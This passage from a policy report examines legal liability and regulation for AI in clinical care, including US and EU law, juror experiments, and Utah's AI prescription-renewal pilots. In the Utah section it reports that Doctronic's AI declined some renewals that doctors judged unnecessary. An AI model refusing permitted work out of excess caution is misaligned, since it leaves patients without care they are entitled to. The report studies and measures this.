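AI makes a breach harder to prove mainly because there is no settled practice for using it. An expert can say with some confidence how doctors check for pending tests, but not how much of an AI assistant's output a competent doctor checks. Quinn asks whether consulting AI could itself satisfy the duty of care, since English law has accepted that a junior doctor can satisfy it by asking a senior colleague. The analogy seems weak because a senior colleague can examine the patient and has to answer for the advice.

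The patient can avoid most of this difficulty by leaving the AI out of the claim. The patient would argue that a competent doctor checks for pending cultures before sending home someone who has just had a fever. Causation may be harder to prove, because the patient must show that another night in hospital, or a prompt phone call when the culture grew, would probably have prevented the sepsis.

Similarly, a client who sues a lawyer because the lawyer's AI tool missed one contract among 500 must usually show that it would have done better without the error, for example by paying less for the competitor. The lawyer can argue that testing the tool on a sample, as Opinion 512 allows, was reasonable care.

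The patient can also sue the hospital. If the doctor is an employee, the hospital is vicariously liable, which means it must pay for the doctor's negligence even if it did nothing wrong. Many US hospital doctors are independent contractors. In those cases, the patient generally has to show that the hospital presented the doctor as its own.

A direct claim concerns the hospital's own mistakes, such as choosing a bad product or connecting it badly. American courts let patients sue hospitals for carelessly selecting doctors, but it is less clear how carefully a hospital must select products. In *Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital* (1996), a New Mexico appeals court refused to make a hospital strictly liable for defective jaw implants that a surgeon had chosen. It left open whether the hospital should have investigated them, and observed that such a duty would add little safety if hospitals merely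 repeated the FDA's work. The hospital in the discharge case could rely less on that point, because the FDA may never have reviewed the assistant.

The patient has the best direct claim in the version of the case where the laboratory sends only final results, because the hospital controlled that connection. But the patient must first discover that the connection was at fault, which requires the hospital's configuration records and the exact text the assistant received that morning. The vendor may be the only party that kept that text.

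A patient would sue the vendor under product liability law. American courts recognise defects in manufacturing, design and warnings. In many states, a patient who alleges a design defect must show that a reasonable, safer design was available. That could be unusually easy here, because one more line in the system prompt might have prevented the omission. But the patient would need to see the prompt, and the vendor may have since changed it or the model. A language model can also answer the same question differently each time, so failing to reproduce the omission proves little.

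A bigger obstacle is that US courts have often declined to treat clinical software as a product, because they see it as only advising a doctor, who makes the decision. This may be changing for consumer chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character Technologies, whose chatbot a 14-year-old boy had used heavily before he killed himself. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. But the boy used the chatbot directly, with no professional involved, so the ruling offers limited help to a patient whose doctor made the decision.

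FDA review can also protect a maker from lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law blocks most state-law claims over the safety of devices that passed premarket approval, the agency's strictest route. In 1996, the Court had refused similar protection to a device cleared through the 510(k) route, which UpDoc's diabetes software later used. A vendor whose assistant is exempt from FDA review doesn't get this protection either.

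### The learned intermediary rule

Manufacturers normally have to warn the people their products might harm. Under the learned intermediary rule, which most US states follow, the maker of a prescription drug or medical device meets that duty by adequately warning the doctor. Courts reason that the doctor knows the patient, can weigh the risk and decides which warnings to pass on.

If courts apply the rule to the discharge assistant, the vendor can argue that it warned doctors that the assistant may omit pending tests and told them they must check the chart. An adequate warning defeats the patient's failure-to-warn claim, even though the patient never saw the warning. If the warning was inadequate, the patient generally still has to prove that a better one would have changed what the doctor did.

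The main witness on that question is the doctor, who is probably also a defendant. A doctor who admits knowing that such tools miss things helps the vendor and comes close to confessing negligence. A doctor who says nobody gave a proper warning helps the patient's case against the vendor.

California relaxed this requirement in 2024. In *Himes v. Somatics*, its Supreme Court held that a patient can also succeed by showing that the doctor would have passed on a stronger warning and that a reasonable patient would then have refused the treatment. A patient who is told that the assistant sometimes misses tests might at least ask whether any are outstanding.

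The rule covers only warnings. A claim that the assistant was badly designed does not depend on whom the vendor warned, although the vendor will still argue that the doctor's decision caused the harm. Courts may also decline to apply the rule to software that they hesitate to call a product.

Even without the rule, the doctor is easier to sue than the vendor. The patient knows the doctor's name, can obtain the chart and can find an expert on blood cultures, whereas a case against the vendor also needs software experts and the vendor's internal records. But some states cap damages for pain and suffering in claims against health-care providers and not in claims against manufacturers, which gives a badly injured patient a reason to sue the vendor as well.

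The rule makes good sense for a drug with known side effects, but less sense for an AI assistant whose maker warns only that its answers may be wrong. A doctor cannot tell from that warning which of forty summaries to distrust.

### The Alabama heart-screening case

In May 2023 the Alabama Supreme Court ruled on a death that followed a software-based heart screening (*Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, Justia). The majority never calls the software AI.

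Joshua Sampson's father had died of a congenital heart defect at 56, and the family wanted to know who had inherited it. In August 2015 Sampson, who was 29, went to a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, owned by two family doctors. The clinic licensed a screening program of up to 31 tests from HeartWise, a Texas company. Clinic staff ran the tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose employees entered them into its software. The software produced a report that rated each result as normal or abnormal, and no doctor at HeartWise reviewed it.

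The report rated the measurements from Sampson's heart ultrasound as normal. One of the clinic's owners testified that he did not believe the images themselves went to HeartWise, and that nobody interpreted them while Sampson was alive. According to Sampson's mother, a nurse practitioner declared him healthy. Sampson collapsed and died 17 days later. The autopsy found hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a disease that thickens the heart muscle.

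His widow sued HeartWise, the clinic and its owners for negligence. She also sued HeartWise and the clinic for fraud. The trial court ruled for all the defendants without a trial, but the Supreme Court reversed part of that decision.

| Claim | Result | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negligence by HeartWise | Ended | She had not alleged or shown a mistake in HeartWise's own tasks |
| Fraud by HeartWise | Could continue | Its website may have helped persuade Sampson to go |
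| Negligence by the clinic and its owners | Could continue | They had never asked the trial court to rule on it |
| Fraud by the clinic | Ended | Sampson was already there for his appointment when he saw its posters and brochures |

The licence stated that the clinic "retains final decision-making authority with respect to patient care". The court used the licence to work out which tasks belonged to HeartWise, and identified two where HeartWise could have made a mistake: entering the data correctly and having accurate protocols in its software. The judgment is therefore narrower than Bettelheim (2026) suggests in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, which reports that the developer escaped liability because of the licence.

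The widow's complaint accused HeartWise of misreading scans and failing to diagnose Sampson, which were the clinic's jobs. She argued on appeal that HeartWise had designed the program negligently, but she had not alleged this in her complaint and her experts had not said so. Her own cardiologist testified that the program suited people in their 50s, and he blamed the clinic for using it on Sampson, who was 29. The court added that her allegations concerned medical care, which Alabama's malpractice statute governs, and she had conceded that the statute did not apply to HeartWise.

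A patient who alleged that the discharge assistant's design was faulty, and had an expert to support the claim, would therefore be in a much better position than Sampson's widow. The licence would probably not have protected HeartWise if there had been evidence that its protocols were wrong. The clinic and its owners did not win on the merits of the negligence claim against them, so the ruling does not establish how much a doctor may rely on software.

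The revived fraud claim suggests that vendors risk being sued when their marketing promises more than their contracts do. HeartWise's brochure said that its assessment "[e]liminates months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis". But a patient claiming fraud must have relied on the false statement. Even in this case, one justice dissented because Sampson had written on a form that he heard about the clinic from his sister. A hospital patient who has never heard of the assistant's vendor could hardly claim to have relied on its website.

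Sampson died in 2015, and almost eight years later the court was still deciding which claims could continue. Disputes over the language models that hospitals use today could take as long.

### Blame for following advice and for ignoring it

By the time of a trial, everyone knows whether the AI's advice was right. A doctor who followed wrong advice may face the argument that a competent doctor would have known better, while one who rejected right advice may face the argument that the computer gave a clear warning.

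Suppose a sepsis alert is right about 12 of every 100 patients it flags, as the first Epic model was at Michigan. A doctor correctly dismisses the 88 false alarms and treats 11 of the 12 real cases. The jury hears only about the one real case the doctor missed, after the alert had correctly flagged it.

Under traditional malpractice law, doctors are fairly safe from liability if they provide standard care, whatever the software recommends. Legal scholars therefore expected the law to discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice, even when it was good. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested whether potential jurors judge doctors the same way.

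A study recruited about 2,000 US adults in March 2020 and analysed the answers of 1,356. Most of those excluded had failed comprehension checks. Each participant read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a dose five times higher, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed her. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. A higher rating implies a lower risk of liability.

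Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 US adults.

| What the AI recommended | What the doctor did | Rating in 2020 | Rating in 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard dose | Accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 |
| Higher dose | Accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| Higher dose | Rejected, gave standard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 |
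| Standard dose | Rejected, gave higher dose | 3.87 | 4.74 |

Participants cared about both the standard of care and the AI's advice. The doctor in the third row did what the textbooks recommend but was rated no better than the doctor who gave five times the usual dose because the software suggested it. Giving standard care therefore protected doctors less than the legal scholars had expected.

The order of the ratings was the same in both years, and Tacconelli and colleagues treat the second result as a replication. But the gap in ratings between accepting and rejecting standard advice fell from 1.90 points to 0.71. Public attitudes to AI may have changed, or the two samples may have differed.

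Tacconelli and colleagues also asked 248 doctors at four German academic hospitals, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The doctors were more lenient than American laypeople, but they too rated accepting standard advice (6.03) above rejecting it (5.31). They judged a colleague who accepted advice to give the higher dose about as favourably as one who accepted standard advice.

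Radiology is a more direct test, because a scan either shows a bleed or does not. Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave more than 1,300 people two invented lawsuits against radiologists, one over a missed bleed in the brain and one over a missed abnormality in the chest. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives the results for the bleed case.

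| What participants read | Share who sided with the patient |
| --- | --- |
| The radiologist used no AI | Over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist missed the bleed in every case. If the AI missed it too, that helped the defence slightly at most, unless jurors learned the AI's error rate. If the AI found it, that hurt the defence considerably. According to Bernstein, people tend to assume that AI is always right, and they sympathise more with a radiologist who contradicts it once they know it makes errors. A defendant can cite an error rate only if someone has measured it, ideally at the same hospital.

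The team's second experiment, described in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, tested whether a different working method would help. In the scenario, the AI flagged a brain bleed and the radiologist wrongly judged the scan normal. When the radiologist read the scan only after seeing the AI's result, 75% of participants found fault, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after. The second reading did not help the patient, since the radiologist missed the bleed both times. The study, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, had only 282 participants, and AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a second reading would help when the AI misses the abnormality.

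These experiments suggest that jurors blame a doctor less for agreeing with the software's mistaken advice than for overruling good advice. The doctor in the discharge case agreed with the assistant, so a jury might judge that doctor no more harshly than if the hospital had no AI. If the assistant had listed the pending culture and the doctor had sent the patient home anyway, the lawsuit would be much harder to defend. An unsure doctor therefore has a legal reason to defer to the software, which undermines the independent review that US device law relies on.

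None of the participants sat through a trial, heard rival experts or argued with other jurors. Most malpractice claims settle before a jury hears them, although lawyers settle partly based on what they think a jury would do. Jurors may also be less forgiving of the discharging doctor, who never looked for the missing fact, than of the doctor in the cancer story, who chose between two known doses.

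### The EU's new product rules

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which replaces rules from 1985, treats software as a product, whether a hospital installs it or uses it through the cloud. American courts still disagree about whether software is a product. The directive also treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, it covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives the same date as the deadline for member states to write the directive into national law.

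Liability is strict, so a patient must prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but not that the vendor was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider the product's foreseeable uses and its foreseeable interactions with connected products, which would include a hospital's laboratory system.

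The directive's preamble states that warnings are not enough to make an otherwise defective product safe, so a vendor that tells doctors to verify everything can still be liable. The American learned intermediary rule would give that warning much more weight. A third party's act or omission does not reduce the vendor's liability to the patient, so the doctor's failure to open the chart would be no defence if a defect in the assistant helped cause the injury. The vendor also cannot use a contract to cap its liability to the patient.

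Patients also get help with proof. Once a patient has made a plausible case, the court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs, prompts and test results. The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The vendor fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary or foreseeable use.

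A court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the patient shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The preamble gives the inner workings of an AI system as an example of such complexity. The vendor can rebut any of these presumptions.

The second presumption will matter more once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply to medical devices in August 2028. If an assistant cannot keep the logs the law requires, the court must presume that it is defective. This gives the vendor a financial reason to follow safety rules that an overstretched authority may never enforce.

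A vendor can still avoid liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, though some countries can restrict this defence. The defence is very unlikely to work for missed test results, because hospitals have worried about them for years. A vendor can normally also avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, unless software or an update within its control caused it.

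A more promising argument is that the assistant gave bad information, which the directive does not treat as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product merely because its health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The discharge assistant seems different because it is software that processes a particular patient's chart, and the directive explicitly includes AI systems.

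The directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the property is used only for professional purposes, and the destruction or corruption of data, unless the data is used for any professional purpose. It excludes purely financial harm, and discrimination and breaches of privacy on their own. The law firm's client who loses money because of a missed contract gets nothing under it, and neither does a job applicant whom biased software rejects. They must rely on contracts, negligence or discrimination law.

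The directive also does not cover negligence by the doctor or the hospital. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on fault. It would have let courts order companies that provide or use high-risk systems to disclose evidence, and would have let courts presume in some cases that a company's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The withdrawal probably makes little difference to the discharge case, because the proposal did not cover harm caused by a person's decision when the AI had only given advice.

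### The discharge case under US and EU law

Suppose first that the chart showed the culture as pending and the assistant left it out.

| Whom the patient sues | United States | EU, if the directive covers the assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor | Negligence, for not checking the chart | Negligence under national law |
| Hospital | Liable for an employed doctor, and for its own mistakes | Much the same under national law, but possibly strict liability if it built the assistant |
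| Vendor | The patient must show that the assistant is a product, that it was defective and that it caused the harm despite the doctor's decision | Strict liability if a defect caused the injury, even if the doctor was also at fault |
| Model developer | Difficult unless the model itself was defective | Also liable if its model made the assistant defective, unless the vendor's design or instructions were to blame |

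Under the defence in the last row, the model developer can blame the vendor's prompt if it told the model to keep its answers short and the model left out the culture for that reason. The patient can still claim in full from the vendor.

A hospital that builds its own assistant takes on more risk. Under the directive, anyone who develops a product for their own use is a manufacturer, and the preamble extends the rules to products made for publicly funded services. The hospital that runs Qwen on its own premises could therefore be strictly liable for a similar assistant. If Alibaba had supplied the model free of charge and outside any commercial activity, the patient could not sue it under the directive.

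Now suppose that the laboratory sent only final results, so the assistant never learned about the culture. According to Bettelheim, the AMA uses a similar example to argue for laws protecting doctors. In that example, the advice is plausible but based on incomplete laboratory results, and the AMA says the doctor may be unable to verify the inputs. The argument is only partly convincing here, because this doctor could have opened the laboratory page. But the hospital seems more to blame than before, because it connected the assistant to an incomplete feed.

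An EU patient could argue that the vendor should have foreseen such a feed and designed the assistant not to recommend discharge unless it had a list of ordered tests. If the court agrees, the vendor owes full compensation. If it finds the assistant safe and blames the hospital's connection, the patient has to prove that the hospital or the doctor was negligent, without the directive's presumptions.

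The difference can be large even when the facts are undisputed. In an invented case, a court values the injury at 1 million in local currency and finds the doctor 50% responsible, the hospital 20% and the vendor 30%. In a US state where each defendant pays only its own share, a patient who sues all three and wins still loses 300,000 if the vendor is bankrupt. Under the directive, a solvent vendor with a defective product owes the patient the full million and must then try to recover the other 700,000 from the hospital and the doctor under national law.

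## Existing legal tools that reach the people who use a product

A court can decide who pays for the patient's sepsis only after it develops, so prevention is a regulator's job. Despite the limits on its authority, the FDA already reaches some doctors. It sets how many mammograms a doctor must read to stay qualified to interpret them, and for some drugs it makes the manufacturer withhold supply from untrained prescribers. By contrast, British law on self-driving cars relieves the person in the driver's seat of much of the duty to watch the road.

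### Drugs that only certified doctors can prescribe

In 2007 Congress authorised the FDA to require a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS), in addition to a warning label, for certain drugs with serious risks. The strictest kind restricts the drug's sale and distribution, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies (REMS)* (2017). PDR's *REMS Summary of Terms* lists special certification or training for prescribers among the possible conditions. Doctors may also have to enrol their patients, monitor them and document that they counselled them, as FDA's *Roles of Different Participants in REMS* explains.

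Legally, the programme binds the manufacturer. A doctor who refuses to enrol breaks no FDA rule, but cannot get the drug for a patient. The agency thereby influences prescribing without regulating the practice of medicine.

The conditions can be detailed. Letairis treats high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs and can cause birth defects. An FDA document on its programme required prescribers to order and review a pregnancy test before treatment and every month during it for each patient who could become pregnant, and to report any pregnancy to the manufacturer, Gilead. *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)*, an article for family doctors, counted about 75 such programmes as of late 2014, of which 39 went beyond information and included conditions such as certification.

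Certification does not guarantee that doctors follow the rules. Some fast-acting fentanyl products are safe only for patients who already tolerate opioids, and from 2012 prescribers had to enrol in a programme and pass a test on this. Yet Rollman and colleagues reported in *JAMA* in 2019 that between 35% and 55% of patients who received these products were not opioid-tolerant. The FDA later required doctors to document tolerance with each prescription, which is a better rule because it provides evidence about the patient as well as the doctor's training.

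The FDA also has trouble telling whether the programmes work. In 2013 the US health department's inspector general reviewed 49 of them and found that the FDA considered only seven to be meeting all their goals.

Strict programmes can harm patients too. Clozapine, a drug for schizophrenia, can dangerously lower white blood cell counts, so pharmacies could dispense it only if the doctor had reported recent blood tests. The paperwork discouraged doctors from prescribing a drug that helps some patients when nothing else does. The FDA ended the programme in 2025 but still recommends the tests.

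### Restricted devices

REMS apply only to drugs, but the FDA has a related power over devices. The device statute, as published by GovInfo, allows the agency to restrict a device's "sale, distribution, or use" by regulation if its safety and effectiveness cannot otherwise be reasonably assured. The word "use" shows that Congress left users at least partly within the FDA's reach.

Congress lets the FDA restrict a device to people with specific training, or to certain facilities, only if safe and effective use requires it. The FDA may not exclude a doctor merely for lacking a specialist board's certificate.

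In 2021 the FDA restricted breast implants to providers who go through a checklist of risks with each patient. Manufacturers have to enforce this by selling only to those providers. A signed checklist shows that the conversation probably took place, though not that the patient understood it.

The FDA could in principle restrict the discharge assistant to hospitals whose laboratory systems send it a list of ordered tests. That would address the incomplete feed, and the vendor could check the connection before switching the product on. But if the assistant qualifies for the decision-support exemption, it is not a device and the FDA cannot restrict it.

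### Mammography: a federal rule for doctors

For mammography, Congress regulated users directly. The Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992 requires every facility to hold a certificate, and the conditions cover the doctors as well as the machines. The details are in *Quality standards*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR).

Before reading mammograms independently, a doctor normally needs a state licence, 60 hours of education in mammography, and 240 examinations read under supervision within six months. After that, the doctor must read at least 960 examinations every two years, or about nine a week. A doctor who falls short must read more under supervision before working alone again. A new type of mammography requires eight hours of training.

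The facility must also measure results. At least once a year it calculates, for each doctor separately:

- the share of patients with positive mammograms who had cancer
- the number of cancers found per 1,000 screening patients
- the share of screening patients called back for more images

A designated doctor reviews the figures and tells the other doctors their results. The FDA and the states inspect facilities every year and can impose fines or suspend certificates, according to the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Improving Breast Imaging Quality Standards* (2005). If poor quality at a facility seriously endangers patients, the authorities can require it to notify everyone affected.

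The FDA reviews mammography machines and the AI software that reads the images, and it also oversees the facilities where doctors use them, so medicine's usual split between regulating products and regulating practice does not apply. Suppose radiologists start deferring to a new AI tool that flags too many healthy women. Their callback rates would rise, and the facility's next audit would show the increase, but the facility would still have to work out that the tool was the cause.

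The audit is weaker on missed cancers. A facility must follow up all positive mammograms, but it has to investigate a missed cancer only if it learns of one. If another hospital finds the cancer a year later, the first facility may never know. The regulation also sets no minimum score, so a doctor with a poor detection rate can still satisfy the rule as long as the facility calculated that rate.

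Mammography is unusually easy to regulate this way because the task is narrow, the equipment is distinctive, and a biopsy usually shows whether a positive reading was right. The rules are still expensive to follow, since each facility needs a yearly survey by a medical physicist, training records for its staff and a system for tracking results. Reading quotas also make it harder for doctors in sparsely populated areas to stay qualified. Congress could write similar rules for hospitals that use AI to discharge patients, but it could not realistically do so for every task a doctor might give a chatbot.

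### Paired standards in the English health service

In England, the standard DCB0129 covers manufacturers of health IT systems, and DCB0160 covers the organisations that deploy them, such as hospitals. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that manufacturers must manage clinical risks, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. The deploying organisation must assess and manage the risks of using the system in its own setting.

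For the discharge assistant, DCB0129 should lead the vendor to record that the product may omit a pending test and that it needs a list of ordered tests to avoid this. DCB0160 should then lead the hospital to check whether its laboratory system sends such a list. According to the NHS England consultation page, the standards cover electronic records and clinical decision support generally, so they do not depend on whether the assistant counts as a medical device. This scope suits hospital AI better than the FDA's does.

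Health bodies need only "have regard to" the current versions of these standards, which date from 2018, according to the review document. NHS England's guide for developers, *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*, nevertheless calls compliance "legally required". Parliament has since changed the law to allow binding standards, for health bodies from July 2025 and for IT suppliers from February 2026. NHS England expects future revisions to use these powers.

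Enforcement is the main problem. In 2025, NHS England held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, health organisations and safety officers, and participants consistently found the compliance mechanisms insufficient. They wanted better tracking, clearer consequences for breaches and closer links to inspections. According to Mediformatica's *DCB0160 standard*, clinical safety officers had warned in January 2025 that organisations' past failures to comply could endanger patients.

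Some suppliers face an outside check. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* describes a purchasing framework in which a national safety group reviews the supplier's documents before authorising release. That review covers the manufacturer's standard but not the hospital's, so it would reveal that a vendor had never considered pending tests, but not that a hospital had connected the wrong feed.

Every focus group wanted to keep mandatory standards and identified AI governance as a gap. Participants also wanted stronger monitoring after a system goes live, and requirements that increase with risk. From June 29 to September 11, 2026, NHS England consulted on revising both standards. The revision could make the hospital's duty binding, but it may mostly produce more documents unless someone inspects hospitals' assessments.

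American hospitals have a voluntary counterpart. The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI issued their guidance in September 2025 and planned to follow it with a voluntary certification. URAC, another health care accreditor, has launched an AI accreditation with separate tracks for developers and users, much like the English pair. Voluntary schemes mostly attract hospitals that already do the work. The Joint Commission could change that by adding AI checks to its main accreditation, which many hospitals use to show that they meet Medicare's conditions.

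### Self-driving cars: moving the duty to a company

All these tools add duties for users or put conditions on them. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which applies in Great Britain, removes some.

Under the Act, the government can authorise a car as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without a person monitoring it. A company, called the "authorised self-driving entity", must agree to answer for how the car drives. The person in the driver's seat becomes the "user-in-charge" and, while the car drives itself, cannot be prosecuted for offences that arise from the driving, such as speeding or running a red light.

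Even with the immunity, the person must insure the car and take over the driving when it signals them to. The car must give them enough time to do this, and must be able to deal safely with a person who does not respond. Once the time is up, the person is responsible for the driving again.

Regulators can fine the company or withdraw the car's authorisation, and a company that hides safety information may be guilty of a crime. An injured person can claim from the car's insurer under a 2018 law without proving who was at fault, and the insurer can then claim against the manufacturer.

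This is nearly the reverse of Elish's moral crumple zone. A company that wants to sell a car nobody has to watch must first accept responsibility for its driving. The Act also restricts companies from marketing ordinary driver assistance as self-driving, so they can't advertise a car that drives itself and then argue in court that the driver should have been watching. A medical equivalent would stop a vendor from advertising the discharge assistant as reliable enough that doctors needn't read charts while its contract required them to check everything.

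The weak point is the handover, because a user-in-charge who has spent an hour reading a novel may drive poorly for the first minute, as the pilots of Flight 447 flew poorly when their autopilot disconnected. There is no evidence yet on how well the Act handles this, since the government doesn't plan to implement it fully until the second half of 2027.

A car can also detect many of the situations it can't handle, such as heavy snow or the end of a motorway. But a discharge assistant with an incomplete laboratory feed would get no signal to hand over to the doctor.

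### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is testing whether an AI company can take over part of a doctor's work in stages. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax a rule for one product for a limited time, but only together with the agency that regulates the industry. By October 2026 the pilots included Doctronic, Legion Health, Nolla Health and August AI (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

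Doctronic renews prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The signed contract, published as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), covers about 190 common drugs, including antidepressants and blood thinners. The AI cannot prescribe controlled substances, start a new drug or change a treatment plan.

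The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks a national prescription database for a more recent prescription. The patient then answers questions about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness, and the software either approves the renewal or sends the case to a doctor. Pharmacists can see that an AI approved the renewal, and they or the patient can ask for a doctor's review.

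Nolla's AI goes further by issuing new prescriptions, but only for acne and only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. Legion, which renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs, also has stages, which the Utah Department of Commerce has published.

| | Nolla | Doctronic | Legion |
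| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor approves before the prescription goes out | First 100 patients | First 250 patients | First 250 requests |
| Doctor reviews every decision afterwards | Up to the 500th patient | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests |
| Doctor reviews a sample | Weekly | 5–10% each month | Monthly |

Loosening review gradually is sensible, but these numbers are too small to reveal rare harm. Suppose an AI makes a dangerous mistake with one patient in 1,000. There is a 78% chance that Doctronic's first 250 patients would include no such mistake, and a 29% chance that the first 1,250 would include none. For Nolla's first 500 patients, the chance is 61%. Missing such a mistake matters less for acne creams than for blood thinners.

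Patient numbers also don't specify how well the AI must perform. Legion must reach more than 98% agreement with doctors in its first stage and more than 99% in its second. Doctronic's agreement includes such rates among its benchmarks but sets no minimum. The state has written that Doctronic must show consistent safety before moving on, so officials must decide what is good enough.

#### Early results

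In May 2026, Doctronic published results from its first five months. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two thought the renewal was appropriate.

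The 97% figure is generous because it counts a renewal as appropriate even if the first doctor would not have approved it yet. It also implies that the second doctor sided with the AI in about two-thirds of disputes. Even 97% would fall short of Legion's pass mark, although the two companies may count agreement differently. The sample was small, and the doctors who judged the AI worked with Doctronic. The state has started an independent review.

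The AI was also too cautious at times. It declined to renew in 28% of cases, and doctors considered 31% of those referrals unnecessary. Doctronic can adjust the system to approve more, but would then need to test again whether the extra approvals were safe.

A more basic problem is that the doctors judged whether a renewal was appropriate from what the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a recent kidney test, neither the AI nor the doctor would know about it, and they would probably agree. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) considers whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record, and compares this with the information doctors have when they renew prescriptions now. The comparison is fair, since many renewals already involve no contact with the patient, but agreement rates cannot show what difference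 the missing record makes. The American College of Physicians similarly argues that agreement rates alone do not show an AI is safe to use independently.

About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible vulnerabilities. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, most of which it planned to measure later. After seven months Doctronic was still in its first stage, with a doctor approving every renewal, so the pilot had not yet shown what happens when renewals go out without a doctor's approval.

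The company and the state also describe the next stage differently. Under the agreement, doctors will review every decision for the next 1,000 patients after it is made. Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic will sample 10% of cases. If that is the current plan, the second stage will involve about a tenth of the checking the state originally agreed to.

#### Who answers for a bad renewal

Utah agreed not to take licensing action against Doctronic for authorising renewals, as long as the company follows the contract. It gave the same protection to a doctor whose name appears on an AI renewal but who had no direct contact with the patient. This resembles the immunity for a user-in-charge and is reasonable for the same reason, since the doctor may not have seen the case.

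The protection covers only discipline. The agreement leaves patients' legal remedies intact, so a patient could presumably still try to sue the doctor. British law gives an injured person an insurer to claim from, whereas Doctronic's agreement requires the company to have adequate financial resources but not insurance. Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind AI malpractice policy, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. Patients would be better protected if the state made such cover a condition of the pilot and published the minimum amount.

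Nolla's later agreement is stricter about contracts. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim or limit liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs. Nolla must also show the state those terms before launch. General-purpose developers do use such disclaimers, and Nolla can probably accept the ban because its AI does so little.

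#### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it learned of the Doctronic agreement only afterwards. Eleven of its 14 members signed a letter seeking immediate suspension. The state refused because a doctor was still approving every renewal, and pointed out that the board's role is advisory (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). The two sides have since set up a joint working group.

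The state gave a good answer about the risk to patients at the time, but the board had a better point about procedure. The pilot changes who does a doctor's work, so the people who oversee doctors should have seen the plan first.

Utah also cannot waive federal law. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal rules technically do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene. The pilots therefore depend partly on the FDA's decision not to intervene, which could change. Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor, considers most of Doctronic's drugs low-risk but warns that approval for one use of AI can quickly lead to much wider use.

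### What could work for a general-purpose model

Unlike Doctronic and Nolla, the developer of a general-purpose chatbot cannot tell a regulator exactly what its product does. A legal tool that works for chatbots therefore has to be based on something other than an exact description of what the product does.

| Tool | What it attaches to | Main difficulty with a chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Certified prescribers | Supply of a drug | Doctors can get the same answers from an ordinary account |
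| Mammography rules | One medical task | Each task needs its own rules and measures |
| DCB0160 | A system an organisation deploys | The hospital may lack safety documents from the developer |
| Automated Vehicles Act | A company that vouches for the product | No developer can vouch for every use |
| Utah's pilots | One product with a fixed list of tasks | The list would have no end |

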